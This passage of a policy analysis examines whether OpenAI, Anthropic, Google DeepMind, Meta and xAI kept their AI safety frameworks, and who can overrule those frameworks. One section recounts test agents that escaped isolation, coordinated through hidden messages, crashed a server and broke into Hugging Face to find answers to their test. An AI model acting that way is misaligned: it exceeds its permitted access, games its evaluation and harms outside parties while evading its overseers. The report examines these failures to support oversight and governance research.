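The critics somewhat overstate the change in outside testing, since the older promise also left the decision to OpenAI. The loss in the first row is more serious. The last row is surprising because California requires a framework to address the risks of internal use.

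Anthropic published a separate document for legal compliance in December 2025. Stelling and colleagues scored the voluntary policy instead because it was more comprehensive.

One would expect this if legal penalties make developers promise less. A company can keep ambitious goals in a voluntary document and put only what it is sure of achieving in the binding one. There are also more innocent explanations. For example, a company that operates under several laws may want one document that matches their wording. The voluntary document still has some legal force, because California forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But if OpenAI now broke the promise at the centre of the February complaint, the state would probably find it harder to bring a case.

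### Astra and the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI's framework faced its hardest challenge in the summer of 2026, when some of the company's models broke out of a test and attacked another company, and a new model called Astra approached the Critical level for cybersecurity.

OpenAI had weeks of warnings before AI agents it was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Not For Private Gain, the agents were meant to be isolated but had begun leaving messages for one another on an improvised board by May. On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI repaired it and resumed testing three days later. The agents then got onto the internet and broke into the platform because, according to KQED, they had reasoned that it might hold the answers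 to their test. About 700 agents took part, and OpenAI needed a week to realise that its own models were responsible.

OpenAI had systems for monitoring its models' reasoning, but they were not running on these tests. Similarly, staff at the Texas City refinery had records of earlier dangerous startups, but managers never reviewed them. It isn't clear that OpenAI breached its framework, which lists monitoring as one possible safeguard but does not require it in every test.

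On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had paused reinforcement learning, in which models learn from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. It also estimated that its expanded monitoring added about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

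It is less clear whether OpenAI kept its promise about Critical models. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. The framework contains no such safeguards, because OpenAI expected to update it before any model reached that level.

OpenAI said on 7 August that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). It continued smaller-scale training under stricter controls and restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September, it confirmed that Astra was Critical and declared its safeguards sufficient (*Path to Astra*, 2026). It released the model two days later (*Safety overview*, 2026).

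OpenAI could argue that it followed the rule, because it had specified adequate safeguards by the time it confirmed the designation. It had also tested them. Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited requests in cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests based on the Hugging Face attack, GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual protections pursued forbidden targets 56% of the time, and Astra never did.

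The critics reply that OpenAI was improvising. It had promised to review the Preparedness Framework at least once a year but had not updated it for 17 months, so there was no earlier standard against which to check the new safeguards. A developer that writes the standard after seeing the model can make sure that the model passes. OpenAI may have set a demanding standard anyway, but outsiders could not tell from the framework. Some of the delay was also a response to the attack, so it doesn't show what OpenAI would have done if the framework had been the only reason to stop.

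State officials could do little about the attack under California's law. Its rules on disclosure and enforcement didn't cover the attack, according to a Politico report cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. In a letter that could embarrass OpenAI but not penalize it, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and officials from other states complained in August that the company had failed to confirm that its test environment was isolated.

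### Did all three leading developers retreat?

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) says in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that all three leading developers have retreated from their safety promises, or found ways around them, within the last two years. The article gives no examples.

The accusation fits Anthropic, which withdrew its promise to pause. It also fits OpenAI reasonably well, if having a weaker plan for legal purposes counts as working around a stronger one. The GPT-5.3-Codex case is less convincing evidence because OpenAI disputes it. The third company is presumably Google DeepMind, but evidence of a specific retreat by that company is missing.

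Google DeepMind's framework would make a retreat harder to detect. Stelling and colleagues found that it relied heavily on optional wording, such as safeguards that "may include" certain measures. The company could leave out one of those measures without breaking a promise. The framework also set no limit on acceptable risk from misaligned models, and described its thresholds for them as exploratory.

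Meta made a firmer promise to stop development if its safeguards failed, but only for a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. If a rival had already released a model with the same dangerous ability, Meta could argue that its own model was not unique.

The clearest examples outside Anthropic and OpenAI come from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Stelling and colleagues report that it released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the usual document describing a model's tests, although it had promised to share its results. Grok 4 also exceeded cyber thresholds in a draft of xAI's framework, and the final version, published the next month, omitted them. The thresholds may have been poor ones, but removing them after the model had exceeded them invites suspicion.

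### Who can overrule the framework?

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework gives final decisions to the chief executive or someone he chooses. The Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but company leaders appoint its members and can act without it. Changes to the framework follow the same process, so the person who wants to release a model can also approve changes to the rules for its release. The board can reverse these decisions.

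The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board gained a stronger position when the company restructured in October 2025. Under agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, the committee can halt the release of a model and belongs to the non-profit that controls the company. The company's directors must also ignore shareholders' financial interests when they decide on safety and security.

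The committee has used its power. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified at a trial in May 2026 that it had twice formally requested a delay to a model, and that its requests for more information had delayed others. He said nobody had resisted. This is the best evidence that a separate body has changed a frontier developer's decision. But Kolter's quoted testimony doesn't name the models or give the reasons for the delays or their length, so it doesn't show whether the committee stopped something dangerous or only asked for a few more days.

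Not For Private Gain doubts that the committee can supervise the company closely. Its members are part-time, and there is no public sign that it has its own staff. As of September, Kolter was the only director of the non-profit who did not also sit on the company's board. The critics could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier escapes before the Hugging Face attack. BP's board also had a safety committee, but the reports it received left out much of what people at the refineries knew.

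Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company. In April 2026, version 3.2 of the policy allowed the trust to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers, and required the company to brief it regularly. Letting the trust approve reviewers avoids one weakness of audits in which the firm alone chooses the auditor. But none of these powers lets the trust veto a model's release, and the company's log of changes up to May 2026 records no decision that the trust altered. The chief executive announced the November delay, so it shows that management can restrain itself without showing that the trust can make it do so.

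Anthropic was the only company in Stelling and colleagues' study to describe in detail an executive responsible for risk. In February 2026 it updated a separate policy on reporting violations, giving staff more ways to raise them. These arrangements could help if managers start to ignore the Responsible Scaling Policy, but they can't prevent the company from changing it.

Google DeepMind and Meta had the third- and fourth-lowest governance scores of the twelve. Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, so its leaders answer to a parent company with many other businesses. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes, so other shareholders could not outvote him if he decided to waive the framework. There is no documented case of him waiving it, or of anyone at either company using its framework to stop a release that Zuckerberg or Alphabet wanted.

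### Why it is hard to credit a company's structure

Anthropic and OpenAI both have unusual bodies that are supposed to put safety ahead of profit, and they have the best-documented delays. They also have the best-documented retreats. Both companies publish more detailed frameworks and attract more scrutiny than other developers, which makes their good and bad decisions easier to find, so their records don't establish that these bodies caused the delays.

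All the companies also face competition, which gives them a similar reason to weaken their promises, whatever their structure. Anthropic's promise to pause became harder to keep as its rivals improved. A company with a more powerful trust might have kept the promise, or its trust might have agreed that pausing alone would achieve nothing.

Government pressure also makes the delays harder to interpret. ARI reports that in June 2026 the Trump administration effectively restricted the deployment of Anthropic's most advanced models and asked OpenAI to withhold GPT-5.6 temporarily. A developer that slowed down later that year might have done so because its managers were worried, because its framework called for it, or because it expected officials to intervene otherwise.

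The record is also very short. Until California's law took effect in January 2026, no American state could fine a developer for breaking its own framework, so most of the earlier promises were voluntary. A handful of episodes at two companies is too few to show how developers usually behave. Better evidence would come from several companies whose models reached the same threshold at about the same time, under frameworks fixed beforehand. Researchers could then see which companies stopped and who made the decision.
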